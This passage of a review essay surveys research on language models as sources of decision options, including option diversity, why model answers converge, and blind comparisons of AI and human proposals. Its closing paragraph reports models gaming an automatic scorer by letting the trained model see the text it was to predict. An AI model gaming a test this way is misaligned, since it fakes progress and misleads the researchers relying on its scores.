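The researchers then applied the method to discussions of a hypothetical pandemic among groups of disease control experts. *LAMDA* also describes an extension that combines opinions from several sources, which could help a group keep track of options that members raise and then forget. But a diagram drawn from a discussion mainly organises what people have already mentioned, so better choices on the test problems don't show that the model found new options.

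In *An Experimental Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Bohanec, Rajkovič and Rajkovič (2025) followed a decision from the first list of criteria to the final choice. They used DEX, a method in which the analyst arranges criteria in a tree and writes rules for combining them. In June 2025, they asked ChatGPT-o3 and DeepSeek-V3 to help a hypothetical buyer in Slovenia choose an electric car for up to €35,000.

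Both models produced long, organised lists of criteria in about a minute, including winter range, local servicing and resale value. The researchers judged the lists comparable to the work of the best university students, and thought that starting from them could save days or weeks. The models were also good at finding cars on sale and looking up their details, though some of the information was out of date. Finding products that sellers have already listed is easier than inventing options, as a hospital board would have to do when deciding how to use a half-empty ward.

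The models were less reliable at applying the method. ChatGPT-o3 scored the cars with a weighted average instead of the rules it was supposed to use, and in one session ChatGPT gave 3.15 as the answer to a sum that comes to 3.2. Models often changed the criteria or the rules between prompts without notice, so a user could judge two options by different standards. Bohanec and colleagues therefore recommend using language models to suggest criteria and options, and specialised software to evaluate them.

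The models could also suggest changes that the user had no power to make. When the researchers asked what would have to change for the Fiat 500e to earn a better rating, ChatGPT suggested lengthening the car's body to make room for luggage and passengers. That would raise the score, but Fiat would have to do it.

Bohanec and colleagues, who have worked with DEX for decades, judged the answers themselves, without a reference list. Their study is useful for seeing where a model fails to help, but it can't show what share of the worthwhile options the models found.

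### Missing repeats with newer models

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of the Reddit test or the objectives test with models from late 2025 or 2026. This is a serious gap because the scored lists came from small models that are now about two years old. Newer models follow detailed instructions better and can draft and revise a list before showing it, so they would probably produce fewer repeated objectives and fewer means objectives. It is harder to predict whether they would also leave out fewer important objectives.

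Simon and Siebert ran some of their prompts on larger models available in early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They report that the main results broadly held across models, though Gemini wrote shorter lists. They did not publish scores for those lists, so their results do not show how much a stronger model improved completeness.

### Good options missing from the reference list

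A repeat with newer models would still need a better way to score options that nobody has listed. Suppose a researcher studying Rothbury in early 2017 had used the commissioners' five options as the reference list, and a model had suggested a care home with flexible NHS beds. None of the five was quite that, so under a strict matching rule the suggestion would have added nothing to the model's coverage. If the researcher had measured the share of the model's suggestions that were on the list, it would have counted as an error. On Kostiuk and colleagues' measure, it would have counted as creativity. Each measure would have given the suggestion the same score as selling the site for a hotel, even though it is close to the scheme that opened in 2023.

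Overlap with an expert list becomes a worse measure as models get better at finding good options that experts miss. A model that offers five better options instead of repeating the experts' list gets no marks for overlap. Experts can correct for this by judging each addition on its merits. Simon and Siebert did so for drug development, where the model suggested a diverse portfolio of drugs as an objective. The published set had no such objective, but they treated it as a reasonable difference in scope and did not mark it down. They also raised the completeness scores for one subject after an author of the original paper told them that the objectives the model had left out were relatively unimportant.

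The overlap between two lists can roughly indicate how many options are missing from both. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate fish populations. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and count the marked fish in the next. If two people independently write lists of *a* and *b* options, and *m* options appear on both, the total number of options is about *a* × *b* / *m*. In the defence-energy example, lists of nine and 12 objectives with six in common would imply a total of 18. The two lists contain 15 between them, so about three would be missing from both.

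The same calculation gives more than 500 possible actions for a typical Reddit post. That is hard to believe for an everyday problem, and is another sign that the program missed matches or that people and models tend to suggest different kinds of action. The method assumes that every option is equally likely to appear on a list. If people and models both find the obvious options and miss the obscure ones, the true total will be higher than the estimate. The estimate also doesn't measure how good the missing options are.

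A fairer test would follow Gettys's approach to the parking problem. Researchers would combine the human and model lists, remove duplicates, and ask judges to rate every option without knowing its source. People and models alike would then be marked down for missing any good option in the combined list, including one that only a model suggested. Judges could still undervalue unfamiliar options.

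## How varied model suggestions are, and what makes them more varied

When a hospital board asks a model for fifty options, it has to work out how many are really different, because fifty options that depend on the same premise can be worth less than five independent ones. Researchers measure variety in several ways, which can give different results for the same set of answers.

### Similarity, distinct ideas and the size of the pool

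An embedding is a list of numbers that a program computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose three suggestions for a half-empty ward have these embeddings:

| Suggestion | Embedding |
|---|---|
| Turn the ward into a care home | (3, 4) |
| Convert the ward to a nursing home | (4, 3) |
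| Send nurses to patients' own homes | (4, −3) |

Researchers usually compare embeddings by cosine similarity. They treat each embedding as an arrow, multiply the matching numbers of two arrows, add the products, and divide by the product of the arrows' lengths. All three arrows in this example have a length of 5, so the care home and the nursing home score (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 0.96. The care home and the visiting nurses score 0, and the nursing home and the visiting nurses score 0.28. The average of the three pairs is 0.41, and a lower average means a more varied set. The calculation takes little computing and needs no human judge, but wording, tone and length all affect the score.

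The alternative is to count distinct ideas. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, treat two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Under that rule, the three suggestions might contain two ideas. A plain count ignores how often each idea comes up, so some researchers compute an effective number of ideas:

effective number = exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*)

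where *p* is each idea's share of the answers. If eight of ten answers propose a care home, one proposes visiting nurses and one a minibus, the count is 3 but the effective number is 1.9. If the split is four, three and three, the effective number is almost 3.

Neither measure estimates how many different ideas a user would get if she kept asking. Capture–recapture, a method ecologists use to count fish, gives a rough estimate. AlgorithmWatch's *Are all LLMs the same?* compared lists of 100 dated events from several chatbots. Two lists from ChatGPT had 18 events in common on average, which implies a pool of about 556 events (100 × 100 / 18).

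The repeats within one long run of answers can also be used to estimate how many ideas a source has. If it has *N* equally likely ideas, *n* answers contain about *N*(1 − e^(−*n*/*N*)) different ones. Suppose 100 answers about the ward contain 80 different ideas. Then *N* is about 215, the next 100 answers should add about 50 new ideas, and the 100 after that about 32.

Both estimates can be far too low because a model is much more likely to list some ideas than others. Suppose a model can produce ten obvious ideas and 1,000 obscure ones, and each list of 20 contains all ten obvious ideas and ten random obscure ones. Two lists then share about ten ideas, which implies a pool of about 40, although the real pool holds 1,010. A low estimate can therefore mean that a model keeps repeating the same ideas even though it could produce many others.

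### Repetition within and between models

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar models' answers to open-ended requests are. In the study, 25 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, each answered 100 requests drawn from real chatbot conversations, 50 times per request at a temperature of 1. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's 50 answers to a request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82.

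A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret. Answers to different requests score only 0.1 to 0.2, but they have no topic in common, and Jiang and colleagues offer that range as a guide to the scale, not as a matched baseline. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) used the original answers to make a fairer comparison. They had Claude Fable 5 label the core idea of each answer, then compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. The median similarity was 0.70, and 20% of these pairs scored above 0.8. When they grouped the answers by clustering the embeddings instead, the figures were 0.72 and 32%.

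Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same question in the same style. But pairs of the answers Jiang and colleagues collected still exceeded 0.8 similarity two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas, so some of the similarity does come from repeated ideas.

The labels also make the results clearer for one request, to write a metaphor about time. Schaeffer and colleagues gave it to 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. In the answers they re-examined from 43 older open models, the share was 90.2%. The other answers included comparisons to thieves, sculptors, glaciers and candles. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and nobody knows how often they would do so if given the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but did not use them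 because they suspected that a language model had written most of them.

*NoveltyBench* includes a human comparison. Zhang and colleagues asked 20 models for ten separate answers to each of 1,100 requests and used a trained classifier to count the different ones. They also computed a utility score out of 10, using a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people prefer, to rate the quality of each answer. The score gives no credit for repeats and discounts each successive answer by 20%.

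| Model | Different answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 2.25 | 2.64 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 6.74 | 2.81 |

A model that gave the same perfect answer ten times would get a utility score of 2.24, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored barely higher. The smallest Llama model gave the most varied answers, but many must have been poor, because its utility was lower than GPT-4o's. The counts are approximate. The paper gives the classifier's agreement with human labels on 100 test pairs as 79% in one place and 71% in another.

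Eight of the researchers each answered 100 of the requests, and together they gave more varied answers than the three leading models tested on the same requests. Asked for the best car to buy in 2023, GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five of the answers the paper prints, while the eight people named eight different cars. One of those cars was a 2025 model, which shows that varied answers can also be wrong. The comparison is a fair test of whether one model can replace a group, but it doesn't show that a model's answers are less varied than a single human adviser's, because one person asked the same question eight times would also repeat herself.

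### Models from 2026

Newer models still give similar answers to everyday questions. *When every AI model gives the same advice* (Neely, 2026) reports that Cody Collier put such questions to 65 models from 30 companies and recorded 127,918 answers. Asked for a book that will change your life, the models chose *Man's Search for Meaning* 73% of the time. Asked what to study, they said computer science 90% of the time. Asked where to put $10,000, they chose an index fund in 98% of the answers that named any option.

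An independent recount of Collier's data gave slightly different figures but the same pattern. He tested the models without a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or any memory of the user, so people using an ordinary chatbot might see more variety. Agreement is also more worrying on some of the three questions than on others. An index fund is standard advice for most savers, so near-unanimous answers to that question may simply be good advice. But no single subject is right for 90% of students, and advice to study it would get worse if they all followed it.

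The names people publish are a further sign of convergence. In *Why AI gives everyone the same name*, Schipper (2026) gave 19 models ten naming tasks in 505 runs. Ledgerly was one name the models favoured. Programmers created 803 projects called Ledgerly on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2026, up from 10 before. Some may have chosen the name without AI, but two developers who had picked the same name as Schipper's word game told him that an AI had suggested theirs.

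Models agree less when they have to rank things. Magic Numbers' *AI Model Groupthink* (2026) asked 12 models for their top three in various categories and scored each model against the consensus of the other eleven. A score of 1 meant that a model gave the same three items as the consensus, in the same order. DeepSeek's model scored highest at 0.59, and Claude Haiku lowest at 0.32. The unusual answers seemed more likely to be interesting than better. For example, Gemini recommended painting a bedroom terracotta, while the other models recommended green, cream and greige.

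There is much less evidence on strategic problems. A post on a game developers' forum, *If you hate LLMs, there's hope*, quotes an article about "trendslop", researchers' term for fashionable workplace advice from language models. The article reports that models treat "augmentation" as progressive and "commoditization" as outdated, whatever the situation. If so, different companies would get the same recommendation, though a model might still be able to list many options for any one company. No one appears to have counted the distinct options that current models produce for a policy or strategic decision.

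### Why the answers converge

Language models tend to give common answers partly because they learn to predict likely text. The river is a common metaphor for time in human writing, so a model trained on that writing should produce it often. But prediction alone can't explain why a common answer crowds out the others. If half of all people would say "river", a model that predicted them perfectly would also say it half the time at a temperature of 1.

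Picking random numbers shows the gap in variety between models and people, because no number is a better answer than another. Artificial Wasteland's *The Same Dice* (2026) reports an experiment in which 40 fresh copies of one Claude model each picked a number from 1 to 100, and all 40 picked 37. People have favourite numbers too, but 40 people would not all pick the same one.

Post-training probably does much of the crowding out. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), Jiayi Zhang, Simon Yu and colleagues propose that the people who rate answers prefer familiar text, even when a less familiar answer is just as good. Their model of this effect is simple. If several answers are equally good and an answer had probability *p* before post-training, its probability afterwards is proportional to

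*p*^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Here α is the strength of the raters' preference for familiar text, and β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour. If three equally good options start at 50%, 30% and 20%, and γ is 4, post-training moves them to about 87%, 11% and 2%. A mild preference among raters can have this effect if the penalty is weak.

The researchers found the preference for familiar text in existing collections of human ratings. Experiments also provide evidence that post-training reduces variety. In a 2023 paper, Robert Kirk and colleagues compared models trained on example answers with models that had gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model scores the answers. Reinforcement learning made the answers substantially less varied.

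Jiang and colleagues add weaker evidence from 25 human ratings per answer. Reward models' scores correlated less with the average human rating among answers that people considered about equally good. A reward model could therefore arbitrarily favour one of several good answers. But correlations usually fall when the range of quality is narrow, even if the scorer is equally accurate, so this result doesn't establish that reward models penalise variety.

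Different companies' models give similar answers, and neither prediction nor post-training explains this by itself. In a small example from the forum post *What’s up with different LLMs generating near-identical answers?*, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were asked for a funny joke, and all replied that scientists don't trust atoms because they make up everything. The engineer Emily Wenger, whose work appears in Duke University's *AI vs Human Creativity*, suspects the cause is shared training data, since commercial models all learn from the internet. Developers may also train on text that other companies' models wrote, which would have the same effect. Jiang and colleagues mention both possibilities but don't test them.

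Shared data and post-training probably reinforce each other, because shared data makes the same option most likely in each model and post-training makes each model choose it more often. If two models both choose among three options with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, they pick the same one 38% of the time. If post-training then shifts both to 87%, 11% and 2%, they agree 76% of the time.

### Changing how the software samples

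In the worked example, a temperature of 4 would restore the original 50%, 30% and 20% if the software drew whole options. But it draws tokens, and at high temperatures it also draws unlikely tokens in the middle of words and sentences, so the text stops making sense.

Jiang and colleagues tried to avoid this by raising the temperature to 2 and adding min-p sampling, which discards any token less than a tenth as likely as the most likely one. The share of cases with an average similarity above 0.8 fell from 79% to 61%. Schaeffer and colleagues question whether min-p helps at all, because a reanalysis of its inventors' human evaluations found no advantage in quality or diversity over ordinary sampling. Whether or not min-p helps, the user of an AI advisor has little to gain from this setting.

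### Changing the prompt

In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang and colleagues got the most varied answers by keeping the earlier ones in the conversation and simply asking for a different one each time. Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro then roughly matched the variety of the eight people. GPT-4o and Gemini also scored higher than the people on utility, though a reward model judged the quality. Rewording the request each time, or telling the model to aim for unique answers, helped only a little. A board should therefore get more varied options by asking repeatedly in one conversation than by starting new ones.

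Step-by-step prompts can increase variety further. In *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (2024), Lennart Meincke, Ethan Mollick and Christian Terwiesch asked GPT-4 for products that would sell to college students for under $50. Of the prompts they tried, the one that produced the most varied ideas had the model list short titles, revise the list to make the ideas bolder and more different, and then write the descriptions. Its ideas were nearly as varied as those from groups of people, and it had the largest estimated pool of unique ideas. They measured only variety, so the result doesn't show whether the bolder ideas were better. Models that reason before they answer may gain less from these steps.

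Verbalized sampling means asking a model for several answers and the probability of each. A model asked for one joke tends to give the one it produces most often, but when asked for five jokes with their probabilities, it tends to give a spread closer to what it learned before post-training. In creative writing, *Verbalized Sampling* reports 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as with a direct request, and larger gains for more capable models. Factual accuracy and safety did not suffer. The probabilities deserve little trust, and a commissioner who reads that a care home has a probability of 0.4 learns something about how typical that answer is, but not whether it would work.

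Assigned personas give less clear results. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery who avoids clichés. One measure of the spread of the embeddings more than tripled, from 13.8 to 44.8, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could be chance. Among answers with a recognisable core idea, the share giving the most common one fell from 48% to about 35%. However, the share of answers without a recognisable core idea roughly doubled from 20%, so the answers may have become more varied partly by becoming less clear. Because the prompt combined a persona with an instruction to avoid clichés, the experiment can't separate their effects.

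Neely reports that in Collier's experiment, telling a model to avoid the obvious answer led everyone to the same second answer. The instruction is still useful to one person who wants a second option, but it doesn't help competitors who are trying to differ from one another.

### Adding other models, local facts and chance

Asking a second company's model adds only slightly more variety than asking the same model again. In the AlgorithmWatch comparison, a list from ChatGPT and a list from Gemini shared 14 events, while two lists from ChatGPT shared 18. Two lists of 100 therefore contain 186 different events if they come from both companies and 182 if they come from one. Getting the four extra events takes almost no effort, but a second model is a poor substitute for a different kind of source.

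How people combine the answers can matter more than how many models they ask. Azhar and Warren (2026), in *Why one AI is better than four*, report that when they blended several models' answers, they kept only about a quarter of the good ideas that had come from a single model. They also describe an Anthropic experiment in which four AI agents all had evidence pointing to the wrong option, but only one or a few had the facts pointing to the right one. After discussion, most model families chose correctly in 17% to 36% of runs and Mythos 5 in about 85%, while a single agent with all the evidence nearly always did. Like the students in Oklahoma, models seem to do better when someone merges their separate lists than when they have to reach agreement.

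A model continues the text it is given, so adding local facts changes which options it is likely to suggest. Neely reports that specific detail about the user's situation was one of the few things that shifted the answers in Collier's experiment, but he gives no figure for the effect. At Rothbury, a commissioner could have supplied the patients' journey times, the budget figures and the names of local care companies. Unlike a persona, such facts should also make the suggestions more suitable. But gathering them takes time, and some may be confidential. They may even narrow the list to ways of using beds if the user describes only the ward and its empty beds.

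Randomness also makes the answers more varied, provided it comes from outside the model. When *Artificial Wasteland* told its 40 copies of Claude to pick a number that few of the others would choose, 18 picked 60. They had all used the same session identifier as a source of randomness. Copies that received a private token or a shuffled list spread their picks about as well as dice rolls would have. *String Seed of Thought* (2025) uses a related method, in which the model writes a random string and derives its choice from it.

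A board could have a model list twenty kinds of approach, then choose one at random to develop first. This would stop the board from always starting with the model's top suggestion. But if that suggestion is usually better than the rest, choosing at random lowers the average quality of the options the board studies.

### Training for variety

Developers can also change which answers they reward during post-training. In *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025), Jack Lanchantin and colleagues generate many answers to each request, then train the model to prefer a rare, high-quality answer over a common, low-quality one. The characters the model invented had 45.6% more diverse attributes than with standard training, and its stories were 74.6% more diverse. Judges preferred the model's answers about as often as before.

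*Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) adds measures of creativity, such as novelty and diversity, to the training objective. *Thinking Outside the (Gray) Box* (2025) trains two small models, with 7 and 3 billion parameters, on a score that combines an answer's originality with its value. Methods like these need some measure of quality, or the model could be rewarded for original nonsense. Quality is fairly easy to measure for stories, because readers can say what they like, but it is harder to measure for a decision about a hospital ward, because raters would have to recognise an unusual option that works.

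Schaeffer and colleagues argue that prompts, and not only training, can bring out the rarer answers, because models already produce them some of the time. Training would still help people who never think to ask for something different.

### Different wording and different options

Most of these gains are in embedding diversity, and how well that reflects differences in strategy is debatable. Embeddings are good at detecting large differences. Answers to unrelated requests have similarity scores of about 0.11, while answers to the same request that express different ideas score about 0.70. A researcher with 10,000 suggestions can therefore use embeddings to find near-copies quickly, and when many answers share whole phrases, they usually share an idea too.

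Within a single request, embeddings work much less well. Schaeffer and colleagues found that similarity only modestly predicted whether two answers expressed the same idea. With their poet prompt, the embeddings spread out dramatically while the number of ideas hardly changed. Zhang and colleagues found that standard measures of text similarity often disagreed with people about whether two answers were really different.

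Embeddings could overstate or understate the differences between options at Rothbury. "Close the ward and build a wellbeing centre" and "retire inpatient provision in favour of a community health hub" have few words in common but describe the same plan. "Reopen the 12 beds" and "reopen the 12 beds for a one-year trial" are worded almost identically, but only the second includes a planned stopping point. A residential care home and a nursing home also sound alike, but in England only the nursing home must have registered nurses, which could decide whether the option works for patients who would otherwise be in hospital.

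Counting distinct ideas avoids some of these errors, but the count depends on who is judging. Someone drawing up a first list might reasonably treat the care home and the nursing home as one idea, but someone writing the contract would have to treat them as two. Zhang and colleagues count two ideas as distinct if a reader would benefit from seeing both, so their rule produces different counts for these two people.

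For someone choosing among options, two are similar if they would succeed or fail together. Nobody has established how to convert embedding similarity into a correlation between two options' values, so a similarity of 0.8 does not mean a correlation of 0.8. A board could better judge which options would succeed or fail together by writing down what each one needs to work. The care home and the nursing home both need an outside operator, while visiting nurses need staff who are willing to travel. If forty of fifty suggestions need the same operator, the board should ask for options that don't, even if the forty are worded very differently.

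## Blind comparisons of AI and human proposals

Suggestions can differ in every important way and still all be poor. To test whether a model's proposals are as good as people's, researchers mix the two and ask judges to rate them without telling them who wrote which. Most of these comparisons used models from 2022 to 2024.

### Business plans rated by investors

Csaszar, Ketkar and Kim (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Decision-Making*, randomly picked ten business plans submitted to a European accelerator that gives start-ups €30,000, mentoring and office space. The accelerator had accepted five and rejected five. For each plan, they gave GPT-3.5 the entrepreneur's description of the problem and had it write the rest, including the solution, the market and how to reach customers. They also used a model to correct spelling and grammar in the entrepreneurs' originals, so that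 clean prose would not favour the AI versions. In February 2024, 250 Americans with investing experience rated all ten businesses, each seeing either the entrepreneur's or the AI's version of each plan, chosen at random.

| Investors' response | Average for entrepreneurs' plans | AI versions, all ten | Against the five rejected plans | Against the five accepted plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined score, in standard deviations | −0.07 | +0.14 | +0.29 | 0 |
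| Would accept the start-up | 57% | +5 points | +7 points | +3 points |
| Would like an introduction | 51% | +3 points | +8 points | −2 points |
| Likelihood of investing, out of 100 | 46.7 | +2.6 | +5.9 | −0.8 |

GPT-3.5 improved on the weaker plans and roughly matched the better ones. The entrepreneurs' accepted plans scored 0.55 standard deviations above the rejected ones, and the model closed about half of that gap. Improving weak plans helps someone choosing one business to back only if one of those plans becomes better than the best existing plan.

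Ten businesses is a small sample, and the investors could express interest without committing any money. The model also started from a problem that an entrepreneur had already found and described, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model can formulate a problem, which may be harder than proposing a solution.

### Novelty, value and feasibility

Boussioux, Lane and colleagues (2024), in *The Crowdless Future?*, compared GPT-4 with the entrants to an online contest for circular-economy business ideas, meaning ways to make money by reusing materials that companies would otherwise throw away. The contest attracted 125 people from various industries. The researchers produced GPT-4's ideas in two ways, either opening a new conversation for each idea or continuing a single conversation and telling the model to make each idea different from the ones before. Then 300 judges each rated 13 solutions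 from a pool of 54 by the entrants and 90 from each GPT-4 method.

*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that the crowd's ideas averaged 3.51 for novelty, compared with 3.23 for GPT-4 in new conversations and 3.47 in the continued one. The crowd also had more of the most novel ideas. GPT-4's ideas scored 2.7% higher on strategic viability (the rating closest to feasibility), 4.3% higher on environmental value, 4.6% on financial value and 3.0% on overall quality. These advantages are small, but the AI ideas took about 5.5 hours to produce, compared with an estimated 2,520 hours for the crowd's.

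An earlier comparison, *Conceptual Design Generation Using Large Language Models* (2023), had a similar result. Expert raters found GPT-3's product designs more feasible and useful than a crowd's, but much less novel. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) contrasts Boussioux's result with a 2024 study by Joosten and colleagues, which found the opposite on novelty. In that study, ChatGPT's ideas for sustainable packaging scored higher than professionals' on both novelty and customer benefit, but one expert rated all the ideas, which is weaker evidence than ratings from a panel of 300.

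Differences in prompts probably explain part of the disagreement. In the circular-economy contest, telling GPT-4 to differ from its earlier answers closed 0.24 points of its 0.28-point gap in novelty with the crowd. A researcher who tested only new conversations would have concluded that the model was clearly less original.

### Research ideas before and after execution

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) provide the best evidence that experts can find AI ideas more novel than human ones, in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* They paid 49 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle text, $300 each to propose a new way of prompting language models, with $1,000 bonuses for the five best proposals. A program built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet read related papers, produced 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics, removed near-duplicates and ranked the rest. Another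 model rewrote all the proposals, human and AI, in one style. In a small test, experts did no better than chance at telling the rewritten AI proposals from the human ones.

Seventy-nine researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 10. On average, they gave the AI ideas 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations. The AI ideas also scored higher for excitement (5.19 against 4.55) and slightly lower for feasibility (6.34 against 6.61), though the feasibility difference could easily be due to chance. The human ideas may not have been their writers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea specifically for the study, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of their past ideas.

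In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) then had people carry out the ideas. They randomly assigned 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones to 43 researchers, without telling them where the ideas came from. Each researcher spent about 100 hours writing code, running experiments and producing a short paper. Another 58 experts reviewed the finished projects, also blind.

| Average rating | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out | AI ideas, on paper | AI ideas, carried out |
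|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four ratings as proposals, but lower on all four after execution. With only 43 projects, the final difference could be due to chance, but the AI ideas' scores dropped significantly more than the human ideas' scores on every rating.

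Some of that fall may be regression to the mean, since a group that happens to start with high ratings will usually drop when new reviewers rate it. The AI ideas that researchers carried out had scored 6.00 for expected effectiveness, while the AI ideas in the first study averaged about 5.5. The human ideas they carried out had scored slightly below the human average. If both groups had started at their averages from the first study, the AI ideas' extra fall in effectiveness would still have been large, at about 1.0 points instead of 1.8.

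### What reviewers miss on paper

The researchers who carried out the ideas made about three changes per project, such as using a newer model or a different dataset, but left the core methods alone. One AI proposal called for a dataset that doesn't exist. Six others included human checks of the results, which the researchers replaced with automatic ones to save time and money. Reviewers who read one of these six proposals had been excited by its plan to consult native speakers. Leaving out the six projects did not change the conclusions.

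A more important cause was that the first reviewers had no results to look at. Several said they had assumed the method would work when they scored it. Reviewers of the finished projects could see when a method barely beat a simpler one, needed too much computing, or had never been tested against a strong competitor. In the first study, reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their excitement scores (0.85) but almost not at all with their feasibility scores (0.10).

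Ratings of the written proposals were a poor guide to which ideas would turn out well. Si and colleagues found that an idea's overall score before execution had a correlation with its score afterwards of −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones. These estimates are imprecise, and the true correlation for AI ideas could be as high as about 0.3. If it is near zero, picking the highest-rated of fifty AI proposals is little better than picking one at random.

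A hospital board reading a proposal for visiting nurses is in the same position as the first reviewers, and will tend to assume that nurses will apply for the jobs and that patients will let them in. A language model can write a fluent plan based on those assumptions without any experience of either group. The human ideas may have held up better because experts discard ideas they know from experience will fail, though the study did not test this. Before scoring a proposal, the board could test whichever assumption is easiest to check, perhaps by phoning a local nursing agency.

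All of this evidence concerns one kind of research and a model from June 2024. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with newer models and people doing the work.

### Sorting a long list

Someone who asks a model for hundreds of options gets more than she can study. The 4,000 ideas per topic in Si and colleagues' first study included only about 200 distinct ones, judging by the similarity of their embeddings. Reviewers took about 32 minutes per proposal, so one person would need more than 100 hours to review 200, and carrying out all 200 would take about 20,000 hours. She can choose by quick impression, which is noisy, or have a model sort them.

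Models were bad at sorting research ideas. Si and colleagues had half of the reviewers pick out the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, then tested whether other judges could tell the two groups apart. The other half of the reviewers were right 56.1% of the time, where chance is 50%, and the best model judge, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was right 53.3% of the time. The same judge had been right 71.4% of the time at picking which of two papers a conference had accepted, so a good result on one sorting task may not carry over to another. AI ideas that one of the researchers chose by hand scored 5.34 overall, compared with 4.85 for the model's choices and 4.68 for the human ideas.

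The results are better for business models. In *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025) had language models choose the more promising of two business models in the same industry. They used 60 business models written by AI and 60 from a competition, and asked about each pair twice, once in each order. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Promise and Pitfalls of AI in Strategic Decision-Making*, GPT-4 Turbo did best, giving the same answer both times for 80.9% of the AI-written pairs. GPT-3.5 did so for only 29.9% of the competition pairs. Tossing a coin would give the same answer half the time, so GPT-3.5 must often have been choosing by position.

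Asking in both orders cancels a preference for the first or second position. The researchers also pooled answers from several companies' models, with various prompts and assigned roles such as investor or founder. The pooled scores correlated at about 0.67 with human experts' scores in both sets. The top-scoring business model matched the experts' in five of ten industries for the AI-written set and four of ten for the competition set. With six business models per industry, chance would give one or two matches. Adding judgements helped more than varying the models, prompts and roles.

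Pooling works because errors that differ from one judgement to the next partly cancel. Suppose each judgement has a correlation of *r* with the target and a correlation of *c* with each other judgement. The average of *k* judgements then has a correlation with the target of

*r* · √(*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*c*))

If *r* and *c* are both 0.3, the average of ten judgements reaches 0.49. However many more the user collects, the figure stays below 0.55, because averaging can't remove errors that all the judgements share. Models trained on similar text probably share many of their errors.

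In their second study, Csaszar and colleagues used 138 plans from a business school's start-up competition. Three to five investors had scored each plan. GPT-3.5 scored every plan three times on the same ten criteria, and its average scores had a correlation of 0.52 with the investors' average scores. The correlation between two individual investors was only 0.25, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because averages are more reliable than single scores. If individual investors' scores correlate at 0.25, the averages of two separate panels of four should correlate at about 0.57. The model therefore matched a panel's scores about as well as a second panel would have.

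Neither group of researchers checked which businesses succeeded. A model that perfectly imitated investors would repeat their mistakes, including any tendency to favor plans that only look good on paper. GPT-3.5 agreed with the investors least about innovation (0.21) and most about financials (0.57). *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) likewise cites evidence that model-written reviews of papers focus less on novelty than experts' reviews do. An advisor that filters its own list may therefore drop the unusual options that would have made the list useful.

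### Search with an automatic scorer

An automatic scorer can test every proposal, and the model can learn from the results. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built one for two problems in AI research. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 proposed ideas and wrote the code for them, and a program ran the experiments and returned the scores.

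The search ran in rounds of 50 or 80 ideas. After the first round, the model produced half of its new ideas by combining earlier ones that had beaten the starting method, and had to make the other half unlike anything it had tried. It did more combining in later rounds. With GPT-5, this search did much better than generating the same number of ideas without feedback.

| Task | Starting method | Best AI result | Best human result |
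|---|---|---|---|
| Train a small model to solve maths problems (accuracy) | 48.0% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| Train a small language model to a set standard (time) | 35.9 minutes | 19.7 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

The models slightly beat the best student from a Stanford course on the first task, but were far behind the specialists on a public leaderboard on the second. Only Opus 4.5 kept improving as the search went on. When the researchers instead used the scores to train Qwen3-30B, the model's average idea improved but its best did not, because it converged on a few ideas that were easy to carry out.

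Models can also exploit a scorer. Several times during development, they changed the small language model so that it could see the text it was supposed to predict, which gave a good score without real progress. The researchers had to rewrite the test to prevent this.

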